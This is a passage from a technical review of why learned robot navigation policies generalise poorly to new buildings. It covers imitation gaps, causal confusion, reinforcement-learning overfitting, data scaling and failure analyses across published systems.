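The guarantee also assumes that test runs come from the same environment as the demonstrations. It extends to a new building only if the buildings are treated as random draws from the same population, and tens of thousands of demonstrations may come from barely a hundred buildings. In addition, real robots often take continuous speed and steering commands. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors can grow exponentially under continuous control, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent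 this.

### Demonstrators who know the map

Even a policy that copies its training data perfectly can fail if the expert knew more than it does. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two the imitation gap. They prove that a learner with observation $o$ ends up with the average of what the expert does in all the states $s$ that look like $o$:

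$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s)\ \big|\ o\big].$$

One example is a corridor with the goal at one end, chosen at random. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner can see only one square ahead, and the expert it imitates went left half the time and right half the time, so it picks a direction at random at every step. If each end is 10 steps away, the learner needs 81 steps on average to see one of them. A sensible searcher would pick one direction, keep going, and see an end after nine steps. An expert who knows where the goal is never demonstrates this because it has no need to search.

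*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in object search, with six categories of goal in scanned homes. The study trained the same network by behaviour cloning on demonstrations from three sources. The first was a planner with the full map, which took the shortest path to the nearest goal object. The second was a frontier-exploring program, which explored without regard to the goal category until it detected the goal, then took the shortest path to it. The third was people controlling the agent remotely, who saw only its camera view. Because shortest-path demonstrations have fewer steps, the study matched the three sets by total steps, about 12 million each, rather than by number of demonstrations. The table gives the percentage success rates in new buildings.

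| Demonstrator | Demonstrations | After imitation | After reinforcement learning, from equal starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path planner | 240,000 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| Frontier explorer | 70,000 | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| Humans | 77,000 | 64.1 | 66.1 |

The policy trained on shortest paths reached about 48% on a sample of episodes in its training buildings. It had probably learned where things were in those buildings, which didn't help in others. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute its poor result in new buildings to the imitation gap, meaning that the shortest-path demonstrator uses information the learner doesn't have. The frontier explorer and the humans act on what they have seen so far, so a learner can imitate them.

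They then continued training by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. This raised the success rate of the policy trained on 77,000 human demonstrations from 64.1% to 70.4%, and of one trained on 20,000 from 52.0% to 61.9%. During this stage the policy has to continue from wherever its own mistakes leave it, and it is rewarded for any route that works, including ones that no expert would take. The method also relies on a second component that predicts future reward, which imitation doesn't train. When the researchers started with an untrained predictor, the policy trained on 20,000 demonstrations gained only 1.6 points, compared with 9.9 when they trained the predictor first and then phased in changes to the policy.

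The effect of the demonstrations persisted after reinforcement learning. For the last column of the table, Ramrakhya and colleagues chose versions of the three policies that all succeeded in about 48% of the sampled training episodes. After the same further training, the policy that began with human demonstrations did best in new buildings, by about 15 points. A thought experiment by Weihs and colleagues suggests why a bad start can persist. There are four doors. One has a small, certain reward behind it but needs a long code. The other three open freely, but one hides a large reward and two hide penalties. The expert knows which door hides the large reward and opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it learns to pick among those three at random and loses on average. To improve, it would have to stop choosing those doors and find the code by chance.

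The shortest-path result does not always hold, however. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained an object-search policy only on shortest paths, and it succeeded in 57.0% of episodes in new simulated houses. The policy looked into rooms and turned back, though its training data included neither behavior. Training on demonstrations from an exploring planner gave a success rate of 46.5%. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that earlier work used too few houses. They used 10,000 in this experiment, and the rate fell to 43.5% when they drew the same number of demonstrations from 100 houses.

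That still leaves a large difference from the 6.4% in *PIRLNav*, so the number of houses can't be the whole explanation. The image encoder, the network that turns pictures into features, mattered even more. With an older encoder, success in a multi-task version of the system fell from 55.0% to 19.6%. The houses also differed, because a program generated them with one to eight rooms each. An imitation gap does little harm when the goal soon comes into view. The gap therefore depends on the building and the learner as well as the demonstrator, and *PIRLNav* is probably a severe case.

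*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) changes the teacher instead. Its method automatically hides from the teacher whatever the student cannot see, so that the teacher learns behaviour the student can copy.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also learn the wrong cause for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives better.

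To test this, de Haan and colleagues printed the expert's previous action as a small symbol on the screen of several Atari games. In Pong, the policy trained with the symbol predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one trained without it, but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study, in which a policy given the car's recent path matched the recordings better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

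Navigation is prone to this because consecutive actions are so often the same. Suppose the expert walks 5 m down a hallway, turns left through 90 degrees, walks another 5 m and stops. With steps of 0.25 m and turns of 30 degrees, that takes 44 actions. Repeating the previous action is correct for 40 of the 43 that follow the first, so a policy that does nothing else looks 93% accurate on the recording. A robot running that policy walks into the wall at the end of the hallway and keeps pushing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this form of the problem, which affects policies that see their own past observations. Removing that history is not a good solution, because navigators need it. *PIRLNav* instead gave extra weight during training to steps at which the action changed.

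Demonstrations from a planner with access to the map create a subtler version of this problem. If the planner turned left at the last junction, the goal was to the left, so its past turns are good evidence of where to go next. The learned policy's own past turns may have been guesses. If it treats them as evidence too, it will follow a wrong guess to the end of the hallway, a situation the demonstrations don't cover.

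Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. They argue that the learner could observe every relevant variable in the cases de Haan and colleagues studied, so enough varied data and a flexible enough network would have solved the problem. They attribute the failures to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. But they accept that a hidden common cause would produce failures even with unlimited data. The planner's map is such a cause, so the causal account fits this kind of navigation better than it fits some of the original examples.

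*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists recent cases of this problem in robotics, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, each remedy has been specific to one case, except DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive.

### Which of these could semantic knowledge change?

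Semantic knowledge could reduce the accumulation of errors by helping the policy make fewer mistakes, for instance by recognising a doorway or the goal more reliably, but it does not by itself show the policy how to get back to the route. In the 100-step example without recovery, halving the error rate to 0.5% reduces the average time off the route from 37 steps to about 22. The rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to match the effect of a 20% chance of recovery. Written reasoning can accumulate errors in the same way, because each sentence builds on the ones before.

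Semantic reasoning is more likely to help with the imitation gap. A learner without a map can't know where the sofa is, but a semantic prior lets it guess better than chance. Some of the 19-point difference between frontier-exploring and human demonstrations in *PIRLNav* may come from such knowledge, since the people searched with the target object in mind and the program explored without regard to it. The human demonstrations differed in other ways too, so 19 points is a generous estimate of the effect of this knowledge. A policy trained in many homes will also learn something about where objects usually are from its demonstrations, so a language model would add only what those demonstrations lack.

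Few of the best *PIRLNav* policy's remaining failures seem to come from poor knowledge of homes. Ramrakhya and colleagues examined 592 of them. In 20%, the agent saw the goal but did not go to it, and in 5% it went to a similar object, such as an armchair instead of a sofa. In 4% it went in circles, and another 2% fell into a mixed category that included looking for a chair in a bathroom. Better object recognition could have helped with many more of these failures than better expectations about what rooms contain.

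Semantic input does not clearly reduce causal confusion. Labels for the objects in view might lead a policy to rely on the doorway rather than its own last action. But they also add features that could coincide with the expert's choices by chance, and they don't indicate which feature the expert was responding to.

Two systems from 2026 allow a rough comparison of semantic training with practice at recovery, and both kinds of training helped. In *VbotNav-0* (2026), a navigator for indoor and outdoor routes, removing the DAgger data lowered the success rate by 17.0 points. Removing the training on questions about the scene, such as which surfaces the robot can cross, lowered it by 9.2 points. In *DA-Nav*, success fell from 59.0% to 38.9% without written reasoning. It fell to 29.7% without recovery examples, even though that version still had its written reasoning.

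## Does reinforcement learning or more training data close the gap?

Reinforcement learning gives a policy practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but only in the training buildings. With only a few buildings, the policy can earn full reward by memorising them. More buildings make memorising harder. On one standard benchmark, a system trained on 350,000 simulated scenes now does almost as well in new buildings as in familiar ones. That system also started from a pretrained vision-language model, so it isn't clear how much of its success comes from the number of scenes.

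### How reinforcement learning overfits

Let $J(\pi; b)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in building $b$. With $n$ training buildings, reinforcement learning maximises the first quantity below, but the robot's owner cares about the second, the average over all the buildings it might enter:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi; b_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[J(\pi; b)\big].$$

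Suppose only one training house has green walls, and its sofa is at the end of the left-hand corridor. A policy that goes left whenever green walls are in view finds the sofa as reliably as one that searches for it, and faster. Because the reward usually includes a small penalty for time taken, training favours the memorised rule.

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) observed an extreme case in a maze game from Procgen, a set of computer games that generate their own levels. They trained a policy with PPO on only 50 mazes. Its reward in new mazes fell during training and ended up lower than the untrained policy's.

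### The hidden-building argument

One might expect better image features to solve this, since the network would then recognise new walls and doors as reliably as old ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better features cannot solve it completely, even if the new buildings come from the same population as the training ones. The policy's experience $D$ is consistent with many possible environments $M$, and it doesn't know which of them it is now in. Its expected reward at test time is the average over those possibilities:

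$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The building's identity is therefore hidden from the agent, which makes the test partially observable even if the training task was fully observable. Ghosh and colleagues call this kind of problem an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem that is partially observable because the agent lacks knowledge.

Suppose a policy is trained to find the sofa in two buildings. In building A, the entrance hall is blue and the sofa is 10 steps to the left. In building B, the hall is white and the sofa is 10 steps to the right. The policy learns to go left from a blue hall and right from a white one, so it always takes 10 steps. It could instead walk to a doorway from which it can see both sides, but it would then take 14 steps in total. Reinforcement learning discourages this because the 4 extra steps are unnecessary during training.

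The policy now enters a new building with a grey hall, laid out like either A or B. Let $p$ be the chance that it guesses the right side. A wrong guess costs 10 steps out, 10 back and 10 to the sofa, so guessing takes an average of

$$10p + 30(1-p) = 30 - 20p$$

steps. Looking first takes 14 steps in either layout, which is better unless $p$ exceeds 0.8. With no information about the layout, $p$ is 0.5 and guessing takes 20 steps. This assumes that the policy turns back after a wrong guess. It never guessed wrong in its training buildings once it had memorised them, so it may not have learned to do so. In that case it fails half the time.

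An agent that doesn't know whether it is in A or B does best by looking first, even though looking first is not the best choice in either one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unknown test environment may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment it could be, and that a policy that is optimal for one of those environments can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall. The best policy usually needs memory, because what the agent has seen during the episode is evidence about where it is. Random actions are not a reliable substitute for memory, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is.

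Researchers demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The agent must name the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong answer and guessing again until it is right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced a policy that always gave the same answer to the same picture. On a new picture, it was either right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. A version that tried answers in order of confidence did equally well in training and better on new pictures. A navigation policy that keeps searching the same empty room is making a similar mistake.

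As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalised each for disagreeing with the combination of all four. With 200 training levels, this method beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. It also avoided the decline in the experiment with 50 mazes. These are arcade games, so the results support the argument but don't show how much of a robot's failure it explains.

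A semantic prior would help in the two-building example by raising $p$. For instance, a dining table visible on the left might suggest that the living room is on that side too. But guessing beats looking only if the guess is right more than 80% of the time, so a policy that has learned to look around needs the prior less.

### PPO against behaviour cloning in four buildings

Song compared reinforcement learning (PPO) with imitation (behavior cloning) on point-goal navigation. Both policies started from scratch and used the same recurrent network, except that PPO's had an extra output to predict future reward. They trained on 2,000 routes in each of four buildings from Gibson, a collection of scanned interiors. The cloned policy learned from a demonstration of the shortest path for each route, while PPO learned by trial and error. Song then tested both policies on 200 of the training routes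 and 200 new routes in each training building, and on 994 routes in 14 new buildings.

On the training routes, behaviour cloning scored about 96% in both success rate and SPL, and its SPL was 13 points higher than PPO's. On new routes in the same buildings, PPO succeeded in 96.75% of episodes and beat cloning on both measures. PPO also did better than cloning in new buildings, but by a smaller margin.

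Song then gave the cloned policy demonstrations of another 2,000 routes per building. Its score on the original training routes rose to nearly 100%. On new routes and in new buildings, its SPL nearly matched PPO's, but its success rate remained well behind. The cloned policy's SPL equalled its success rate, so it took the shortest path whenever it arrived. PPO arrived more often but took less direct paths, which lowered its SPL. For example, a hypothetical policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 80%. One that succeeds in 95% of episodes with an average path efficiency of 84% has almost the same SPL, but it fails only a quarter as often.

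Training on four buildings instead of one improved both policies in new buildings but lowered their scores on both known and new routes in the training buildings, especially for behaviour cloning. Adding buildings can therefore narrow the generalisation gap partly by making a policy worse in familiar places. Song suspects that the network gets conflicting examples because similar starts and goals require different paths in different buildings, and that a larger network with more data might overcome this.

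### Does PPO stitch old paths together?

Song hypothesizes that PPO's advantage comes from "stitching" together pieces of past experience. An agent that has walked from the bedroom to the hallway in one episode and from the hallway to the kitchen in another might be able to go from the bedroom to the kitchen, though it has never made that journey. Failed attempts would also be useful, because a path that misses its own goal may lead to a different goal. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, trains only on successful shortest paths and learns what they have in common. The experiments don't separate Song's hypothesis from simpler explanations.

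One simpler explanation is that PPO practices recovering from its own mistakes, because it trains in the situations they lead to, and the cloned policy does not. A policy that cannot recover will either follow the shortest path or fail, which would make its SPL equal to its success rate. If it can recover, it will sometimes arrive by a detour, which would put its SPL below its success rate. Song found this pattern, and practice at recovery would explain it without stitching.

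PPO also received information that cloning did not. Its reward for getting closer to the goal relied on the simulator's map, so PPO learned from the map wherever it went, while the demonstrations reflected the map only along the shortest paths. When Song removed this reward, PPO failed completely. PPO generated new attempts throughout training, whereas the cloned policy learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of experience.

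The algorithm itself is another reason for doubt. To stitch two paths together, a method has to use what it learned about the hallway in one episode to judge an action in another. Song's formula for the advantage subtracts the predicted total reward from the actual rewards that followed in the same episode. Implementations often mix predictions into the reward term too, as Wijmans and colleagues do, and Song may have done the same. But PPO as described still doesn't relabel a failed trip to one goal as a successful trip to another. Stitching remembered paths also couldn't explain PPO's lead in the 14 new buildings, where the agent had no earlier paths to combine. It could only have reused general skills, such as going around a table, which is little different from generalising.

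DAgger would be a useful control because it lets the policy learn from its own mistakes without a reward. If a DAgger policy with the same network matched PPO, stitching would not be needed to explain PPO's advantage. It might not match PPO, since reinforcement learning did more than twice as well as DAgger on the seen categories of HM3D-OVON. Recovery practice may therefore be only part of the advantage.

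### Navigating well to the wrong place

A policy can also fail in a new setting while still navigating as well as before. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, but always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and still found its way to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders. The success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so one has to look at where the agent went.

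Varying the mazes did not prevent this, because the cheese was always in the same position. In a related game, the agent had to collect a coin that was normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A house generator that always put the television opposite the front door would carry the same risk, no matter how many houses it produced.

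*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective instead. Regret is the difference between the most reward a policy could have earned in an environment and the reward it did earn. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied environments, but they did not always find the ideal policy.

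### More buildings, from 2019 to 2024

Training in more buildings is the obvious remedy for a policy that overfits because it has seen too few. An early success was the near-perfect point-goal agent from Wijmans and colleagues. One version, trained on 72 good Gibson scans, failed in 3.3% of validation episodes. Adding the 90 Matterport3D buildings reduced the failure rate to 0.4%. Using 332 Gibson scans instead reduced it to 0.6%, even though many were poor reconstructions.

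The agent was still improving after a billion training steps, though it had reached 90% of its best performance by 100 million. Without GPS and a compass, an agent that saw only colour images had an SPL of just 0.15 after all 2.5 billion steps, so the near-perfect result depends on ideal position sensors.

Wijmans and colleagues tested a "blind" agent that had only the position sensors to see how much of their agent's success typical layouts explained. The blind agent managed short trips, which mostly involve turning towards the target and walking straight, but on trips of 20 to 25 m its SPL was 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a camera. Typical layouts can explain some of the success on short trips, but the agent relied heavily on its camera for long ones.

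Object search requires many more examples, and real buildings are slow to scan. In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that generated 10,000 furnished houses in an hour on one workstation. They trained the same network on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses, stopping each time when it succeeded in 80% of training episodes. This equalised performance in training, so any difference in test results should come mainly from the variety of houses. The table gives success rates in per cent on four collections that the policies had not trained on.

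| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR (artist-designed houses) | RoboTHOR (simulated apartments) | AI2-iTHOR (single rooms) | HM3D (scans of real buildings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 53.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 64.9 | 9.7 |

In the two collections with the highest scores, each tenfold increase in the number of training houses added 11 to 14 points. In the artist-designed houses, the success rate more than doubled but remained 53 points below the training level. In real buildings, training on 10,000 houses worked no better than training on 100. The main version of the policy succeeded in 9.0% of episodes in real buildings, and in 53.0% after further training on real scans. The artificial houses evidently lacked something that the scans provided, perhaps realistic images or larger and messier layouts.

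Two later object-search systems, SPOC and *PoliFormer*, were trained in simulated houses and then worked on real robots without further adaptation. SPOC, from Ehsani and colleagues, learned by imitating shortest paths. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead used reinforcement learning, with hundreds of millions of interactions and a transformer for memory. It succeeded in 85.5% of object searches. The previous best was 28.5 points lower, which matches SPOC's 57.0%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can greatly improve success in new houses, but the two systems differ in more than their training method.

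Instruction-following agents need more written instructions as well as more buildings to train in. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) introduced ScaleVLN, a dataset with automatically written instructions for routes in 1,291 additional indoor scenes. One experiment used HAMT, an agent that had already been trained on this data in an early stage. When the final stage of training used only the original Room-to-Room data, HAMT succeeded in 79.5% of episodes in training buildings and 67.6% in new ones, a gap of 12 points. When the final stage also used ScaleVLN data, the figures were 76.4% and 70.5%, a gap of 6 points. About half of this narrowing came from a lower score in the training buildings, much as in Song's experiment with one and four buildings.

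Success rates in new buildings kept rising. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, ScaleVLN raised the best score on the unseen split of Room-to-Room to 81%. A later method, SRDF, reached 85% on the test set, close to human performance, by having one model write instructions and another check their quality, then retraining both. Both results are for the version of the task with fixed camera positions, where the agent avoids most of the difficulty of moving around a room.

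More training data does not always improve navigation. *Lifting Unlabeled Internet-level Data for 3D Scene Understanding* (2026) trained the same vision-language model on two sets of routes taken from internet material, each mixed with Room-to-Room data. The model trained on the smaller set navigated better, with a success rate of 32%. The paper attributes this to the smaller set's routes being longer and more like real navigation.

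### Two large systems of 2026

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes a model built on Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained on 15.6 million samples. About 85% of the samples are movements that the model learns to imitate, taken from instruction following, point-goal navigation, object search, following people and driving. The other 15% are questions and answers about images, including 873,000 samples of written reasoning about navigation. The published recipe uses no reinforcement learning. A small added network turns the model's internal state into the next eight positions on the path.

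A large training set can still cover few buildings. The 5.6 million instruction-following samples come from about 30,000 recorded routes in Matterport3D, which has only 90 buildings. The developers added variety by rewording instructions, changing the camera's height and field of view, and using an image editor to make simulated views look like photographs.

For object search, the demonstrations come from a program that follows corridors, picks a branch at random at each junction, and turns back at dead ends until it reaches the goal, instead of taking the shortest path. They therefore show the kind of hedging that is needed according to the hidden-building argument. The report says that these demonstrations produce a thorough room-by-room search, which finds more goals but takes longer paths. On seen categories in HM3D-OVON, the smaller model had a higher success rate than ABot-N0 (57.7%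 against 55.3%) but a lower SPL (24.4% against 32.1%).

The report's ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time, cover only a few of these choices. Increasing the share of navigation data from 12.5% to 100% improved most tasks, especially following long instructions. Giving the model more image detail raised success from 70.8% to 74.6% on 500 episodes of R2R-CE. A larger model was not consistently better. On R2R-CE with one camera, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% and the 8-billion-parameter model 65.7%, but with cameras on all sides the smaller model scored 69.5% and the larger one 72.1%. None of these experiments tests the effect of the number of buildings, the search demonstrations or the written reasoning in the training data.

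*Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), from Mistral AI, covers far more places, with 2.4 million demonstrated routes in 350,000 simulated scenes. It also starts from a vision-language model, this one with 8 billion parameters and already trained to point at, count and locate objects. At each decision, the model picks the point in the camera image to head for, or gives a distance and a turn if the destination is out of view. Imitation training hides the demonstrator's earlier actions so that the model cannot simply infer the next action from them.

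After imitation learning, the developers used reinforcement learning to train the model in simulation on 35,000 tasks that it could not yet complete reliably. The reward depended only on the model's final distance from the goal, and stopped increasing within 2 m to avoid rewarding further adjustments to its position. The table gives success rates on R2R-CE in per cent.

| Stage of training | Training buildings | New buildings | Gap |
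|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.0 | 73.4 | 2.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 79.4 | 77.4 | 2.0 |

After imitation learning, the gap between familiar and new buildings was already only 2.6 points, and reinforcement learning reduced it by little more than half a point, although the paper says it turned a brittle policy into a robust one. Reinforcement learning helped almost equally in both kinds of building, adding about 74 successes among the 1,839 episodes in new ones. The reported score in new buildings is the highest reached during the run, so the gain may be slightly overstated. On RxR, success in new buildings rose by a similar amount, from 71.2% to 75.1%.

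Even before reinforcement learning, the model scored 6.5 points higher in new buildings than Qwen-RobotNav with one camera. The greater variety of scenes is a plausible reason, but *Robostral Navigate* doesn't report results with fewer scenes. The comparison is also uneven because the simulator's path-finding program moved the agent between the points the model chose, which removed many opportunities to get stuck on furniture. On a real robot, a separate learned controller has to handle that movement.

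### What the pretrained weights may contribute

None of these policies writes out its reasoning as it moves, so their results show how well a policy can navigate without doing so. Many of them may still have semantic knowledge from pretraining. The policies of Song and of Wijmans and colleagues are the clearest exceptions, because they learned to see by navigating and their task required no knowledge of objects. The systems above from *ProcTHOR* onwards use image encoders or whole vision-language models that had already trained on large collections of other data. *ProcTHOR* and the ScaleVLN experiments used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so their policies could already recognise many things before they began learning to navigate.

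In *ProcTHOR*, the gains from adding houses cannot come from CLIP alone, since every version of the policy had it. The gains may still be partly semantic, because the program that generates the houses puts couches in living rooms but not in bathrooms, and cups on kitchen counters. A policy that searches 10,000 such houses can learn where objects belong without any text about them.

A better image encoder improved SPOC more than training it on a hundred times as many houses. But the better encoder provides sharper visual features as well as knowledge of objects, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to semantic knowledge.

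The contribution of the starting weights is unknown for the two 2026 systems because neither report includes a version trained on the same routes from random weights. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* says that models trained only on movements tend to collapse into reactive sequences of actions, and that adding image questions and written reasoning prevents this, but it gives no scores for a model trained without these additions. *Robostral Navigate* describes no such additions to its navigation training, and its model still reached 77.4% in new buildings.

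## What do the failures trace back to?

Researchers separate the causes of failure by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest the same. They have traced much of the generalisation gap in instruction following, and most failures in several object-search systems, to how the policy interprets its camera images. Poor memory and exploration cause a share of failures that varies widely between systems. Motion control and scoring rules cause further failures that knowledge of homes would not prevent.

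### Ruling out the instructions and the route graph

Zhang, Tan and Bansal, who documented the gap on Room-to-Room in 2020, also looked for its cause. Their agent, typical of the time, saw a full panorama at each fixed camera position and learned only by imitation. It succeeded on 56.1% of routes in training buildings and 47.5% in new ones.

Unfamiliar wording does not seem to explain why the agent did worse in new buildings, even though instructions for a different house mention different objects and rooms. The researchers scored how closely each test instruction matched the phrases in the training instructions, and instructions for new buildings matched about as closely as those for familiar ones. The agent did better when the wording was more familiar, but among equally familiar instructions it still did much better in training buildings.

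Another possible cause was that the agent memorised the route graph, the network of camera positions and the links between them. To test this, the researchers trained the agent with all image features set to zero, leaving only the instruction and the graph. It succeeded on 38.5% of routes in training buildings and 41.0% in new ones. An agent can do this well without images because a route takes only four to six moves. Since it did slightly better in new buildings, memorising the graph cannot explain why the agent with images does worse there. Images added 17.6 percentage points in training buildings but only 6.5 in new ones.

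### How far from the training routes?

If the images cause the failures, success should also fall within a single building as the agent moves away from the parts it trained in. The original test routes could not show this drop, because in training buildings they passed through nearly the same camera positions as the training routes. Zhang, Tan and Bansal drew a dividing line through the training buildings, trained the agent on one side and tested it on both. They drew the line once by horizontal position and once by height, which separates floors. The table gives success rates in per cent.

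| Test routes | Divided by area | Divided by floor |
|---|---|---|
| Training building, crossing the training routes | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| Training building, away from the training routes | 52.6 | 47.8 |
| New building | 46.7 | 42.4 |

When training and test areas were split by floor, the agent lost 14.7 points on untrained floors of a familiar building and only another 5.4 in a new building, so most of the loss came from the change of floor.

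Success also fell with distance from the training data. With the division by area, the agent succeeded on 56.3% of routes whose farthest point was 5 to 13 m from the nearest training position, and on 43.6% of those where it was 22 to 57 m away. With the division by floor, success fell from 58.5% to about 43% and then levelled off. Routes that reach farther may also be longer, so part of the decline may be due to their length.

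### Replacing image features with semantic ones

Zhang, Tan and Bansal suspected that houses and rooms have their own styles, so the same kind of object looks different from one to another. Their agent received each view as 2,048 numbers from ResNet, an image-recognition network. These numbers carry a lot of detail about appearance. They replaced the numbers with several descriptions that were more semantic, keeping the agent and its training procedure the same. They repeated the test on Room-for-Room, a related benchmark with longer routes. The table gives success rates as percentages.

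| Description of each view | Room-to-Room, training buildings | Room-to-Room, new buildings | Room-for-Room, training buildings | Room-for-Room, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 30.7 |
| Probabilities of 1,000 image labels | 47.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Areas of detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 32.0 |
| True areas of 42 classes, such as bed or wall | 55.6 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 35.9 |
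| Predicted areas of the same classes | 52.6 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 34.3 |

In the last row, a small network computes the predicted areas from the ResNet features, so these areas contain no information about the image that the features lack. The network did learn from labels the agent never had, but the agent still did 5.8 points better in new buildings when it had less visual information. With the ResNet features, it had probably relied on details specific to the training houses.

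The narrower gap between training and new buildings is less impressive on the longer routes. It shrank from 23.9 points to 3.7, but mostly because success in training buildings fell by 16.6 points, while success in new buildings rose by 3.6. When two other agents received the predicted areas, their success rose by 2.6 and 4.6 points in new buildings but fell by almost 9 points each in training buildings.

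These results are good evidence for semantic features, the first of the three senses of semantic reasoning, but they don't test the other two. The agent received numbers showing how much of each view was bed or wall. It received no information about what might lie beyond the next doorway, wrote no text, and chose its moves the same way as before.

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, made a similar comparison for object search. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with the true label of every pixel as part of its input. When tested with true labels, the agent succeeded in 56.0% of episodes in training buildings and 58.0% in new ones. When a segmentation network instead predicted the labels from the camera's colour and depth images, success fell to 21.7% and 30.8%.

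However, even with true labels, a version of the agent that could not tilt its camera still did 7 points worse in new buildings. The version that could tilt had learned to look at the floor most of the time, and Ye and colleagues suspect it depended on the simple, steady input this gave. Further training with predicted labels raised its success in new buildings from 30.8% to 34.6%, so a lack of practice with imperfect labels probably explains only a small part of the loss.

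### Counting failures in object search

Failure counts are weaker evidence than experiments, because someone has to decide which of several problems was to blame. They do indicate how often each problem arises. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 episodes of modular object search by hand and judged that 120 had failed:

- 68 because the detector misidentified an object, most often taking a bed for a sofa
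- 17 because the agent got trapped in a narrow space
- 15 because it ran out of steps before exploring the whole building
- 11 because it went to the wrong floor
- 7 because it found the target but kept exploring
- 2 because of errors in the map

Another 21 episodes looked successful to the researchers but failed the simulator's strict criterion. Better ideas about where to search might have prevented the 15 exploration failures and perhaps the 11 on the wrong floor, together about a fifth of the 120.

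Misidentification causes so many failures partly because an agent has many chances to make the mistake. Luo, Yue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stubborn* that in a 100-step search, a false detection at any of the first 99 steps ends the episode in failure. If each step carried an independent 1% risk, only $0.99^{99} \approx 37\%$ of searches would avoid a false detection. Raising that to 90% would require a risk of about 0.1% per step. Real errors tend to cluster because successive views are similar, so the actual loss is smaller than this calculation suggests.

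Other counts give different proportions. Ramrakhya and colleagues, whose policy seldom failed through looping or poor exploration, attributed 36% of its failures to dataset faults, mostly missing labels, and 21% to stairs that the agent could not climb. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023) classified 100 failures of another learned policy and attributed 33% to poor exploration, often because the agent kept circling in one part of the house. Recognition failures were about as common. In 19% of cases the agent stopped at the wrong object, and in 13% it saw the goal clearly but did not go to it.

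The causes of failure also vary in recent systems. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports that targets on a different floor caused about twice as many failures as stopping at the wrong object on one collection of scans, but about 30% fewer on another. *GoalVLM* (2026) attributes 43.7% of its complete failures to errors in detecting or locating the target, but it sorts failures only by the agent's final distance from the goal. An agent that stops between 1.5 and 3 m away is counted as a detection failure, although it can end up there for other reasons.

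### Changing perception but not the policy

Wang and colleagues also compared object detectors using simple rules to choose where to go, so that no learned policy could affect the result. With a rule that heads for a random corner of the local map, a detector tuned on images from the same collection of buildings raised the success rate from 77.7% to 83.8%. With a rule that picks frontiers at random, it raised the rate from 71.2% to 79.9%. Under the corner rule, newer detectors without this tuning did no better than the original.

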